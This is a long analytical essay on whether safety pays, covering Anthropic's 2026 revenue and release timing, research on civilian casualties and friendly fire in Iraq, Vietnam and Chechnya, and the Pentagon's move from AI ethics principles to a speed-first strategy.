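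A reputation for safety can also make an accident more expensive. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst described safety as central to Anthropic's brand and called misbehaving models a real investment risk, listing legal liability, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to the trust of corporate customers. A company with such a brand has more to lose from an accident than a competitor that promised less. This gives it a commercial reason to be more careful, but only about accidents that customers would hear about.

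### How much revenue depends on release dates

The filing's accounts are firmer evidence than its risk warnings because they record what has already happened. The table below uses the figures Rijo took from the amended version. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
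|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic also disclosed that model versions from the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. That revenue was $16.956 billion, so the new versions earned at least $13.6 billion. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported an earlier figure of $16.8 billion in mid-October, which gives at least $13.4 billion. On either figure, the new versions earned slightly more than $1 billion a week.

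The $1 billion is the revenue Anthropic puts at risk with each week of delay. The actual loss would be smaller, because many customers would have kept paying for the old versions if Anthropic had released the new ones later.

The loss is the difference between what the company would have earned with the new version and what it would have earned without it. Let V be the weekly revenue from new versions, k the part of that revenue that would disappear without them, and d the number of weeks of delay. The immediate loss is then

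L = k × V × d

The published accounts give a value for V but not for k, so the next table shows the loss for three invented values of k. It sets V at $1.043 billion, which is 80 percent of the third quarter's revenue divided by 13 weeks.

| Part of the revenue that depends on the new version, k | One week's delay | Six weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.05 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 20% | $0.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
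| 100% | $1.0 billion | $6.3 billion |

There are reasons to think k is well below 100 percent. Anthropic has been so short of computing power that it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term supplies in the third quarter. When computing power is scarce, the company can use the same chips to run an older model for customers who would otherwise have used the new one. New versions can also bring in less money per task. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new versions reduced revenue by $600 million.

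Lost revenue is also larger than lost profit, because the company saves the cost of running a model for customers it does not have. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) also pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic records its sales through cloud marketplaces gross, so its revenue includes the share the cloud companies keep.

However, the formula covers only the weeks of the delay, and a customer who moves to a rival during those weeks may stay there. This matters especially at Anthropic, whose net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. At that rate, losing a customer who now spends $1 million means giving up $9 million in a year's time. A short delay that drives away a few fast-growing customers could therefore cost more than a longer one that only postpones everyone's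 upgrade.

Anthropic could probably estimate k from its sales records. In June 2026, shortly after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026). If customers who had been spending $100 on Fable 5 moved $90 of it to older Claude models, k was 10 percent. This estimate might be too low for a planned delay, because customers who expect a model back within days have little reason to look for another supplier. But Anthropic did not choose the timing, so the episode is closer to an experiment than any ordinary release.

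### Safety or skill at programming

Anthropic has built its image around safety more than any other AI company, and its revenue in the third quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses and developers who use Claude to write and check software. They may have chosen it because they thought it was the best model for the job, so the growth doesn't prove that safety attracts customers.

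The trust argument is strongest where buyers cannot judge a product for themselves. Programmers can judge much of a model's work by running the code it writes, seeing whether it passes their tests and trying the same task on a competitor's model the same afternoon. A seller's reputation should matter less to them than to a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records and cannot check every summary.

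The high retention figure supports the same conclusion. If it covered all customers and compared the same quarters, those who were already customers a year earlier would account for nearly 75% of third-quarter revenue. A good reputation helps most in winning a first contract. After a year, a customer knows from experience how well Claude works and has less need to rely on what others think of Anthropic. But that experience includes whether the model leaked data or deleted the wrong files, so some of the extra spending may be due to safety that customers can see.

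The 80 percent figure shows which Claude model customers used, not why they chose Anthropic. Customers who chose it purely for its reputation would have had little reason to hurry to the newest version, since a reputation belongs to the company and not to its latest model. But a bank could choose Anthropic because it seems trustworthy and then always use the company's best model.

Changes over time are more informative. When growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, Mowshowitz blamed a temporary decline in Claude's practical quality relative to other models. He wrote that people disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models; that Fable had problems with data retention; and that OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. If he is right, customers responded quickly when a rival improved, and Anthropic's reputation for safety was not enough to keep them.

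This is suggestive, but growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, and Mowshowitz mentioned claims that people use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's reputation also changed during the period when its models did. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its listing. And a careful buyer might count data retention, one of the problems on Mowshowitz's list, as a safety issue.

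Safety and quality are also hard to separate because a warning about danger can work as an advertisement. In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public, and two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has some sympathy for cynics who see such statements as marketing. A company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. If sales then rise, it may be because buyers admire the restraint or because they want the capability.

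Thompson found that Fable made competing models "feel small and dumb". But he also argued that safety helps Anthropic in a way that does not depend on customers, because the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively. If so, the commitment could make Anthropic more successful without making its models safer.

To separate reputation from quality, researchers would need data in which one changes and the other does not. Suppose that S is a supplier's share of business customers in a given month, Q its models' scores on the tasks those customers care about, and T its reputation for safety. One could then estimate

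S = a + q·Q + t·T + ε

where a is a separate constant for each supplier and ε covers everything else. As in Berchicci and King's work, the constants make the comparison one between each company and itself at other times. If t is close to zero, customers are buying quality. If it is clearly positive, reputation brings in business that quality does not explain.

The estimate requires data from months when a competitor overtakes Claude at programming but no company's reputation changes, and from months when a scandal damages a company's reputation but the models stay the same. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic is close to the second case, because it suddenly changed how people saw the company without changing Claude. Comparing industries would also help. If reputation matters, Anthropic's market share should exceed the share predicted from its test scores by a wider margin among banks and hospitals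 than among games studios.

The most direct evidence may be in purchasing departments' files. Large organisations often score competing bids on several criteria before choosing a supplier, and Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spent over $10 million in the past year. These customers' scoresheets would show how often Anthropic won with a model that scored lower on ability but higher on safety. If the sheets scored data protection separately from precautions against bioweapons, they would also show which of the two had decided the contract.

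## What the record of war shows about restraint and reliability

Armies record where they drop bombs, where the enemy attacks and when they shoot down their own aircraft. Researchers have used these records to test the military version of the argument, which holds that an army that spares civilians makes fewer enemies and that an army with reliable weapons loses fewer of its own people.

### When killing civilians helps the enemy

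Civilians often know who the insurgents among them are and where they have planted bombs. An army needs this information, and people may stop providing it after the army has killed their neighbours. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested this idea in Iraq by counting civilian deaths and insurgent attacks in each of the country's 104 districts, week by week from February 2004 to February 2009.

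Troops kill more civilians where the fighting is heavy, and heavy fighting tends to continue, so simply comparing civilian deaths with later attacks would prove little. Condra and Shapiro therefore relied on the assumption that whether a stray bullet enters an occupied room or an empty one is mostly luck. The data fit this assumption. The number of attacks in a district had a correlation of 0.95 with the previous week's number, but for civilian deaths caused by the American-led Coalition the correlation was only 0.04.

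They then compared districts with similar recent histories of violence. Each civilian the Coalition killed led to 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. The median incident killed two civilians and the average district had about 277,000 inhabitants, so a typical incident led to 0.16 × 2 × 2.77, or about 0.9, extra attacks. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, insurgent attacks fell afterwards, but the evidence for this was weaker.

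The size of the effect is very uncertain. When Condra and Shapiro used a regression on week-to-week changes, they got 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 people for each death, about a sixtieth of their other estimate. They also found no reaction against the Coalition in the less urban half of the districts. Two years earlier, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) had found a reaction in Afghanistan but no similar one in Iraq. Shapiro worked on both papers, and his conclusions about Iraq changed with the analysis.

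The explanation has better support. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq and found that fewer tips arrived after government forces inadvertently killed civilians. The types of attack also fit the explanation. Shootings and roadside bombings, which an informer can help prevent, became more frequent after the Coalition killed civilians, but rocket attacks and other fire from a distance did not.

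During the Vietnam War, American officers rated South Vietnamese hamlets on a five-point scale, from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong insurgents. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) matched the ratings of more than 10,000 hamlets with records of American air strikes within two kilometres. The table shows the percentage of hamlets under moderate or full insurgent control in December 1969, grouped by their rating in July and whether American aircraft bombed them in September.

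| Rating in July 1969 | Insurgent-controlled in December if not bombed | Insurgent-controlled in December if bombed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate government control | 3% | 8% |
| Contested | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate insurgent control | 50% | 61% |
| Full insurgent control | 84% | 92% |

The government did worse in bombed hamlets in every row. But American aircraft bombed fully insurgent-controlled hamlets about ten times as often as fully government-controlled ones, so the bombs may have fallen where the government was already losing. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by also adjusting for control of the surrounding district, and the link remained. Critics had long complained that the ratings made the American war effort look better than it was. Kocher and colleagues replied that a general bias would affect bombed and unbombed hamlets alike.

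Dell and Querubin found a better way to separate cause from effect in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*. The American military used an algorithm that rounded hamlets' scores to help choose targets. A hamlet that scored 3.49 would be rounded to 3 and one that scored 3.51 to 4, although the two were almost identical. By comparing hamlets on either side of such thresholds, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

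### When shelling civilians reduced attacks

The Russian army shelled villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, and the insurgents there attacked less afterwards. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 of these artillery strikes, which killed at least 265 people. One Russian base fired at random times, following a doctrine meant to keep insurgents from moving freely. At the other, most shelling came from accidents and drunken soldiers. Neither seems to have chosen villages by how rebellious they were, which makes the shelling unusually close to an experiment.

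Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the army had not shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelled villages therefore had a larger fall by 0.51 attacks, or 24 percent of their original average. Lyall calculated that the shelling prevented about 71 deaths among Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, with a plausible range of 25 to 120.

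Lyall found no increase in attacks in neighbouring villages, which suggests the insurgents had not just moved next door. The 90-day limit is a more serious weakness, because resentment could take years to produce recruits. Lyall warned against drawing conclusions about who wins a war from such a short period. His data also included no villages where the Russians had tried to win people over, so he could not tell whether that would have worked better than shelling.

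### Why the kind of war matters

Insurgents differ in how much they depend on the people around them. Chechen fighters mostly organised by village, so frightened neighbours could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support, which made them much harder for villagers to influence. Kocher and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason their results differ from Lyall's.

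They also point to a difference in measurement. Lyall counted attacks, but a village can have few attacks either because the army controls it or because the insurgents control it so firmly that they have no need to fight there. The fall in attacks in Chechnya made patrols safer for Russian soldiers, but it doesn't prove that their side was gaining control.

The amount of violence may matter as well. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that civilians who want to survive will support whichever side is more dangerous to oppose. Moderate repression drives them towards the rebels, but extreme repression can kill or capture rebels faster than they can recruit, even if the government also kills more innocent people.

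Zhukov tested this with monthly data from 14 Chechen districts between 2000 and 2012. In one of his models, a district with no government operations in a month had less than one rebel attack in the next. After 100 operations it had 18 attacks, and after 250 it again had less than one. The average was only 17 operations, so the estimates for extreme repression rest on few cases. Zhukov's count of operations also includes arrests and targeted killings, so it measures repression in general and only partly harm to civilians. This may be why he found that moderate repression increased attacks, while Lyall found that shelling a single village reduced them.

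Zhukov repeated the analysis for 71 other countries, using four datasets. The same rise and fall appeared in 60 to 94 percent of the countries, depending on the dataset, although he could do less here to separate cause from effect. He concluded that the logic of such wars "pushes governments to repress massively or not at all".

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who defends restraint as useful. If it is right, a general who cares only about winning should be more careful at low levels of violence, but one who has already used a great deal of violence might do better to use even more. Zhukov hopes that few governments will go that far, and many lack the means. Those that go that far may have to keep a police state afterwards to prevent another rebellion, a consequence that a count of attacks leaves out.

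### When automated weapons hit their own side

The case for reliability looks much simpler, because a weapon that kills its own side's soldiers doesn't help that side win. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the incidents.

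The Patriots did well at their main task, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But the system also misclassified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. The board identified three main failings.

- The electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly.
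- Batteries exchanged too little information with other radars and aircraft, so a crew could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people have little time to think. In Iraq, however, there were nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so even a system that identified almost every aircraft correctly could raise alarms that were dangerous to act on. Suppose, with an invented error rate, that the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. At one error in 1,000 flights, it would raise about 41 false alarms, and more than four fifths of its alarms would be false.

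People contributed to the failures too. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. CNAS (2017), a security think tank, described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

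The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That could also lead to deaths, since a crew that pauses to check a target may let a real missile through. But both risks fall on the army's own side, so an army that cares only about winning has good reason to find the right balance. Even with that incentive, nobody promptly fixed the identification system after it performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve.

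In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the US navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment.

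Other failures kill civilians. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that investigators found that the system had worked as designed but that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Better training might have prevented both this disaster and the Patriot shoot-downs, so some reliability work protects both allies and civilians.

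### What is known about AI-assisted targeting

Newer systems use AI to recommend targets, and there is much less evidence about how often they are wrong. According to Kreps, Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems have generated recommendations on an unprecedented scale and raised concerns about bias and misidentification. She gives no measured error rate for either. Public reports do not make clear what data Gospel uses, although experts suggest it draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance. This evidence does not establish whether the systems are accurate or often pick the wrong people.

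The evidence on speed is firmer, but most of it concerns software development. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began by automatically detecting objects in video, went from training its algorithms to using them live in under a year. Developers of Ukraine's Delta system, which combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, delivered updates in days instead of months. Kreps also credits AI with shortening the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but does not say by how much. None of this shows whether faster armies hit the right targets more often.

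Human review of software recommendations varies between armies and individuals. NATO members use different confidence thresholds for acting on a system's output. Some operators accept a recommendation to save time, while others check even those the software rates as highly reliable. Kreps wants every recommendation to include a record of the time, the model version and the evidence behind it, because commanders can't learn from a mistake unless they can reconstruct how it happened.

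A system's error rate is not enough to tell whether it makes a war more or less dangerous for civilians, because the number of mistakes also depends on how many targets the army approves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst working 40 hours a week approves ten targets and 5 percent are wrong, which is one mistake every two weeks. If software lets the same analyst approve 100 targets a week, the time available for each falls from four hours to 24 minutes. Even if the error rate stays at 5 percent, the army would bomb five wrong targets a week, ten times as many as before, and could still truthfully report that AI was as accurate as its analysts.

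Armies are less likely to discover mistaken strikes on civilians than friendly fire. After Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft, the army knew who had died, and several military bodies investigated. When an air strike destroys the wrong house, the people who could explain the mistake may be dead or behind enemy lines, and the attacker may record the dead as fighters. An army can therefore make its weapons safer for its own troops without learning how dangerous they are to anyone else.

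### Civilians whose deaths cost the army nothing

The findings support avoiding friendly fire and, in some insurgencies, avoiding civilian deaths that lead an army to lose information or territory. Even in those cases, they justify only a limited amount of restraint. RFE/RL reported Shapiro's estimate that avoiding ten average incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan's Helmand Province meant six fewer attacks on American personnel and one fewer American casualty. If a rule requiring troops to hold their fire longer would prevent ten such incidents but cause two extra American casualties, an army that counted only its own casualties would reject it, however many Afghans it saved.

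Elsewhere, the military argument does not support restraint. The Coalition faced no extra attacks after killing civilians in less urban parts of Iraq. Condra and colleagues found no evidence that errant air strikes in Afghanistan increased violence in other areas, so people do not seem to have reacted to news of distant deaths as they did to local ones. In Chechnya, killing civilians by shelling seems to have saved soldiers. Lyall concluded that campaigners' best rhetorical strategy against such shelling is to say that it doesn't work, but that in some wars this will be false.

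The law of war forbids armed forces to target civilians, even when doing so would help them. Forces must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core duties of distinction and proportionality as binding.

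Military advantage counts in the last of these rules, since a more valuable target can justify more unintended harm. But the duty applies even when the army gains nothing from restraint. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals for killing hostages in the Balkans and rejected the defence that military necessity can excuse breaking the law. Lyall considers the Russian shelling a war crime, although he estimates that it saved dozens of soldiers. The duty to verify targets also makes the missing error rates for AI a legal problem, because a commander who doesn't know how often a system is wrong cannot properly judge how many civilians an attack is likely to kill.

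The law sets a minimum standard, like the fixed floor in the earlier model of competition, but a less precise one. Condra and Shapiro point out that the law leaves commanders substantial freedom over tactics, and that people often disagree about what sparing civilians requires. Evidence that restraint reduces attacks can persuade a commander to accept more risk than the law requires. The law also has to be enforced. Russian prosecutors charged some soldiers who had fired artillery at villages while drunk, but Lyall describes the enforcement as weak.

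## The US Defense Department, from ethics principles to "speed wins"

The law of war binds American forces whatever software they use, but in 2018 the Defense Department also promised to set out its own AI principles. It asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose them, and the board spent a year on public hearings, exercises with military leaders and dozens of interviews before publishing its proposals in October 2019.

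The Defense Innovation Board gave both kinds of justification. It called a competitive advantage in AI essential to national security, but also wrote that a military advantage, though central to the department's mission, was not sufficient, because the department was also committed to its values.

In February 2020 Mark Esper, defense secretary in Donald Trump's first administration, adopted five principles based on the board's proposals. SOFREP's *Flexibility and Trust at the Center of Pentagon's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists the principles.

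- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and outsiders to a project can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
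- **Governable:** people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The board had asked the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people. Esper promised only to "minimize" it, but otherwise kept most of the substance.

The argument from speed became more prominent in 2022, when Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, signed the strategy for putting the principles into practice. She said that the new framework helped eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy and "enables us to move faster". She reasoned that commanders who doubt a system will not use it, so the department gains nothing by delivering it early.

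Jane Pinelis, then the department's chief of AI assurance, called responsible AI an "asymmetric advantage" over adversaries, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'*. But she also said that the United States would never sacrifice making sure a system was safe in order to field it quickly. She thought the country needed only to be "fast enough" and better, not the fastest. So at least one senior official had considered that safety might be slower and had promised to accept the delay. She was assuming that the United States could tolerate a rival going faster.

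### Sixty-four tasks

The 2022 strategy divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to offices across the department. Some concerned testing, including independent checks and monitoring of systems in use. Others called for a central collection of examples, tools for buying AI responsibly, and more staff who understood AI. The department also agreed to address AI ethics when it updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

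Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explained to DefenseScoop how such work could save time. The department had few mature procedures for proving that an AI system met safety standards, and promising systems would have to queue unless it could test more of them. His argument implies that the department should respond to slow testing by hiring more testers.

The department carried out part of the plan. In January 2023 Hicks signed a new version of Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The military services and agencies also appointed people to lead their work on responsible AI. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies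 for Congress, that this was one of the first tasks completed, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*.

Much of the rest stalled. Of the strategy's 64 lines of effort, 29 were incomplete as of April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report. The department authorized ten responsible AI posts in 2023, including one for an ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026.

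The council that coordinated the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the strategy, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other parts of the department while it built its own oversight system. The lapse began while Hicks was still in office, so her successors are not responsible for all of it.

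GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, one from each of ten services, agencies and commands. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. An Air Force official complained that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, which makes the principle of traceability hard to follow.

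The department had 378 reported uses of AI, so ten projects cannot represent them all, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. The survey suggests that the policy had some effect on engineers but that managers could proceed without fully complying with it.

### Fewer people to test weapons

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, ordered deep cuts that May to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which has independently overseen the testing of American weapons for more than four decades. He said a review had found functions that harmed the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a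 year.

The office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapon programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Dividing programs by posts gives about 3.0 programs per post before the cuts and 3.8 afterwards. If the office had kept all 265 programs with 45 posts, the figure would have been 5.9.

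Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the officials who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, or some outside their expertise. They thought soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although new cyber and space units grew faster than most others. GAO found a greater risk, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts.

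In a speech on buying weapons that November, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of wasting money on something that fails, and operational risk is the chance that soldiers suffer because they lack what they need. The exchange makes sense if the worst outcome of a hurried purchase is a cancelled contract. But less testing can increase both risks, because soldiers may also suffer when a weapon fails in battle, as American and British aircrews did when Patriot batteries shot them down in 2003.

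Hegseth had some evidence that weapons took too long. In June 2025 the expected time to deliver a first usable version of a major weapon averaged about 12 years, up from 10 years in 2019, and GAO found that programs often blamed problems discovered in testing. But testing doesn't cause these problems, and if a program skips it, the weapon arrives earlier and its users discover the faults. The subtitle of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests requiring mature technologies instead, so that programs can move to rapid delivery.

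The department also cut its work on protecting civilians. Hegseth's predecessor, Lloyd Austin, had approved a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and defended it on moral and strategic grounds. In early 2025 the department moved to close the Pentagon office responsible for this work and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, although Congress had required the center by law.

### The January 2026 memo

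On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate the size of either risk.

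He asked the AI office to report monthly on how quickly seven leading projects deployed their systems and completed each cycle of development. The office would also rank a larger group of projects by speed and impact. Suppliers would have to let the department deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this would be a primary criterion for buying models.

Commercial AI develops so quickly that waiting is a real disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier releases a new model every 90 days and the department takes 60 days to test each one. Soldiers then receive a model when it is 60 days old and use it until it is 150 days old, so its average age is 105 days. Cutting the tests to 30 days lowers the average to 75 days. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better each new model is and what the other 30 days of tests would have found. The 30-day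 target is the same for software that summarises documents and software that helps select targets, although a mistake does far more harm in the second case.

Hegseth also wanted measures of how much people used AI systems and how the systems affected their missions, and future funding was to depend mainly on those measures. They could partly correct for a focus on speed, since a system that arrives quickly but doesn't work should score badly. Pinelis had likewise measured soldiers' trust by whether they would use the equipment. But Hegseth ordered a review of funding for exercises that did not make meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to use a system they distrust. High usage would therefore be poor evidence that they trusted it.

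The strategy includes no measure of wrongly identified targets or harm to civilians. A project leader who has to report deployment speed every month, but not errors, has a reason to test less, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. The effect should be smaller where faults quickly cause missions to fail, and larger where they kill strangers whose deaths nobody investigates.

The strategy also lists testing among the "blockers", along with hiring rules, contracts and security approvals. Hegseth told officials to eliminate blockers to rapid fielding and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

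Finally, he redefined responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department was to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restricted lawful military uses. It was also to put the all-lawful-uses standard into its AI contracts within 180 days, a demand that led it to ban Anthropic. The new definition mainly restricted what suppliers could forbid, whereas the 2020 principles had restricted what the department could do with AI.

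### Which rules survived

Hegseth could not waive statutes, and federal law still required operational and live-fire tests for major weapons. The testing office remained, and the law of war still applied.

But a statute that requires an office does not guarantee that it has enough staff, and may not cover everything the office used to do. By February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster route for buying weapons, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. These programs fall outside its formal mandate, and its staff feared that the armed services would use the route to avoid tests. The office also missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the cuts had affected its work. In August 2026 a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), called the cuts "costly and reckless" and complained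 that the department had offered no analysis to justify them.

The five ethics principles had less protection. Hegseth did not repeal them in the January strategy, but he told the AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with the strategy. GAO still described the principles in October as the basis of responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets for applying them came from a memo, not a formal department instruction. A later secretary can replace that memo with another.

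Directive 3000.09 carries more weight inside the department, but it isn't a statute either. In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the department ninety days to revise the directive. The memorandum also replaced a Biden-era one and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limited how the government used their products.

Commentators disagreed about how NSPM-11 would affect safety. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, was more favourable, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What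 Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the administration was requiring both speed and safeguards. AI systems would have to be reliable, controllable, tested before deployment and monitored during use. The government would also build its own testing infrastructure, including a test range.

If agencies follow that plan, the administration will have restored some of what Hegseth's strategy seemed to discard. Nguyen wrote that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and the Pentagon had not rebuilt those means by the autumn. It accepted GAO's recommendations to charter the responsible AI council and address the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

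Other parts of the agenda moved faster. In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that officials had issued guidance on buying AI that met Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo on 30 November set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The responsible AI council, set up in May 2021, was still waiting for its charter when GAO published its report.

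### Did the argument from speed backfire?

Hicks's argument may have made the reversal easier, because Hegseth shared her goal of speed and only had to reject the claim that ethics served it. The department had also asked its Responsible AI Division both to streamline regulatory barriers and to build trust through rigorous tests, so a new leader could continue the streamlining and neglect the testing.

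The two sides also agreed that the department was using too little AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, Hegseth's head of research and engineering, held that the department had historically under-deployed it. Hicks blamed hesitancy, which better tests could reduce, while Hegseth blamed bureaucracy in the January strategy. One could test these explanations by comparing how long thoroughly tested and hastily tested systems take to get from the start of development to regular use by soldiers. Neither Hicks's statement nor Hegseth's strategy cited such a comparison.

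That absence counts against the idea that Hegseth had simply recalculated the trade-off between testing and speed. He gave no figure for the time lost to testing and did not discuss whether soldiers would use systems they distrusted. He dismissed earlier thinking as utopian and mentioned it alongside diversity programmes, which suggests that he objected to some of the values themselves. A moral defence of the same rules was therefore unlikely to have persuaded him.

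The treatment of the other safeguards supports this reading. Congress created the testing office long before anyone argued that ethics would speed up AI adoption, and Austin had given a moral reason for protecting civilians. Hegseth's department cut both the testing office and the civilian protections within months of his arrival. If the justification had decided which safeguards survived, those with a moral or legal basis should have done noticeably better. The legal basis did help a little, because the testing office shrank but did not close.

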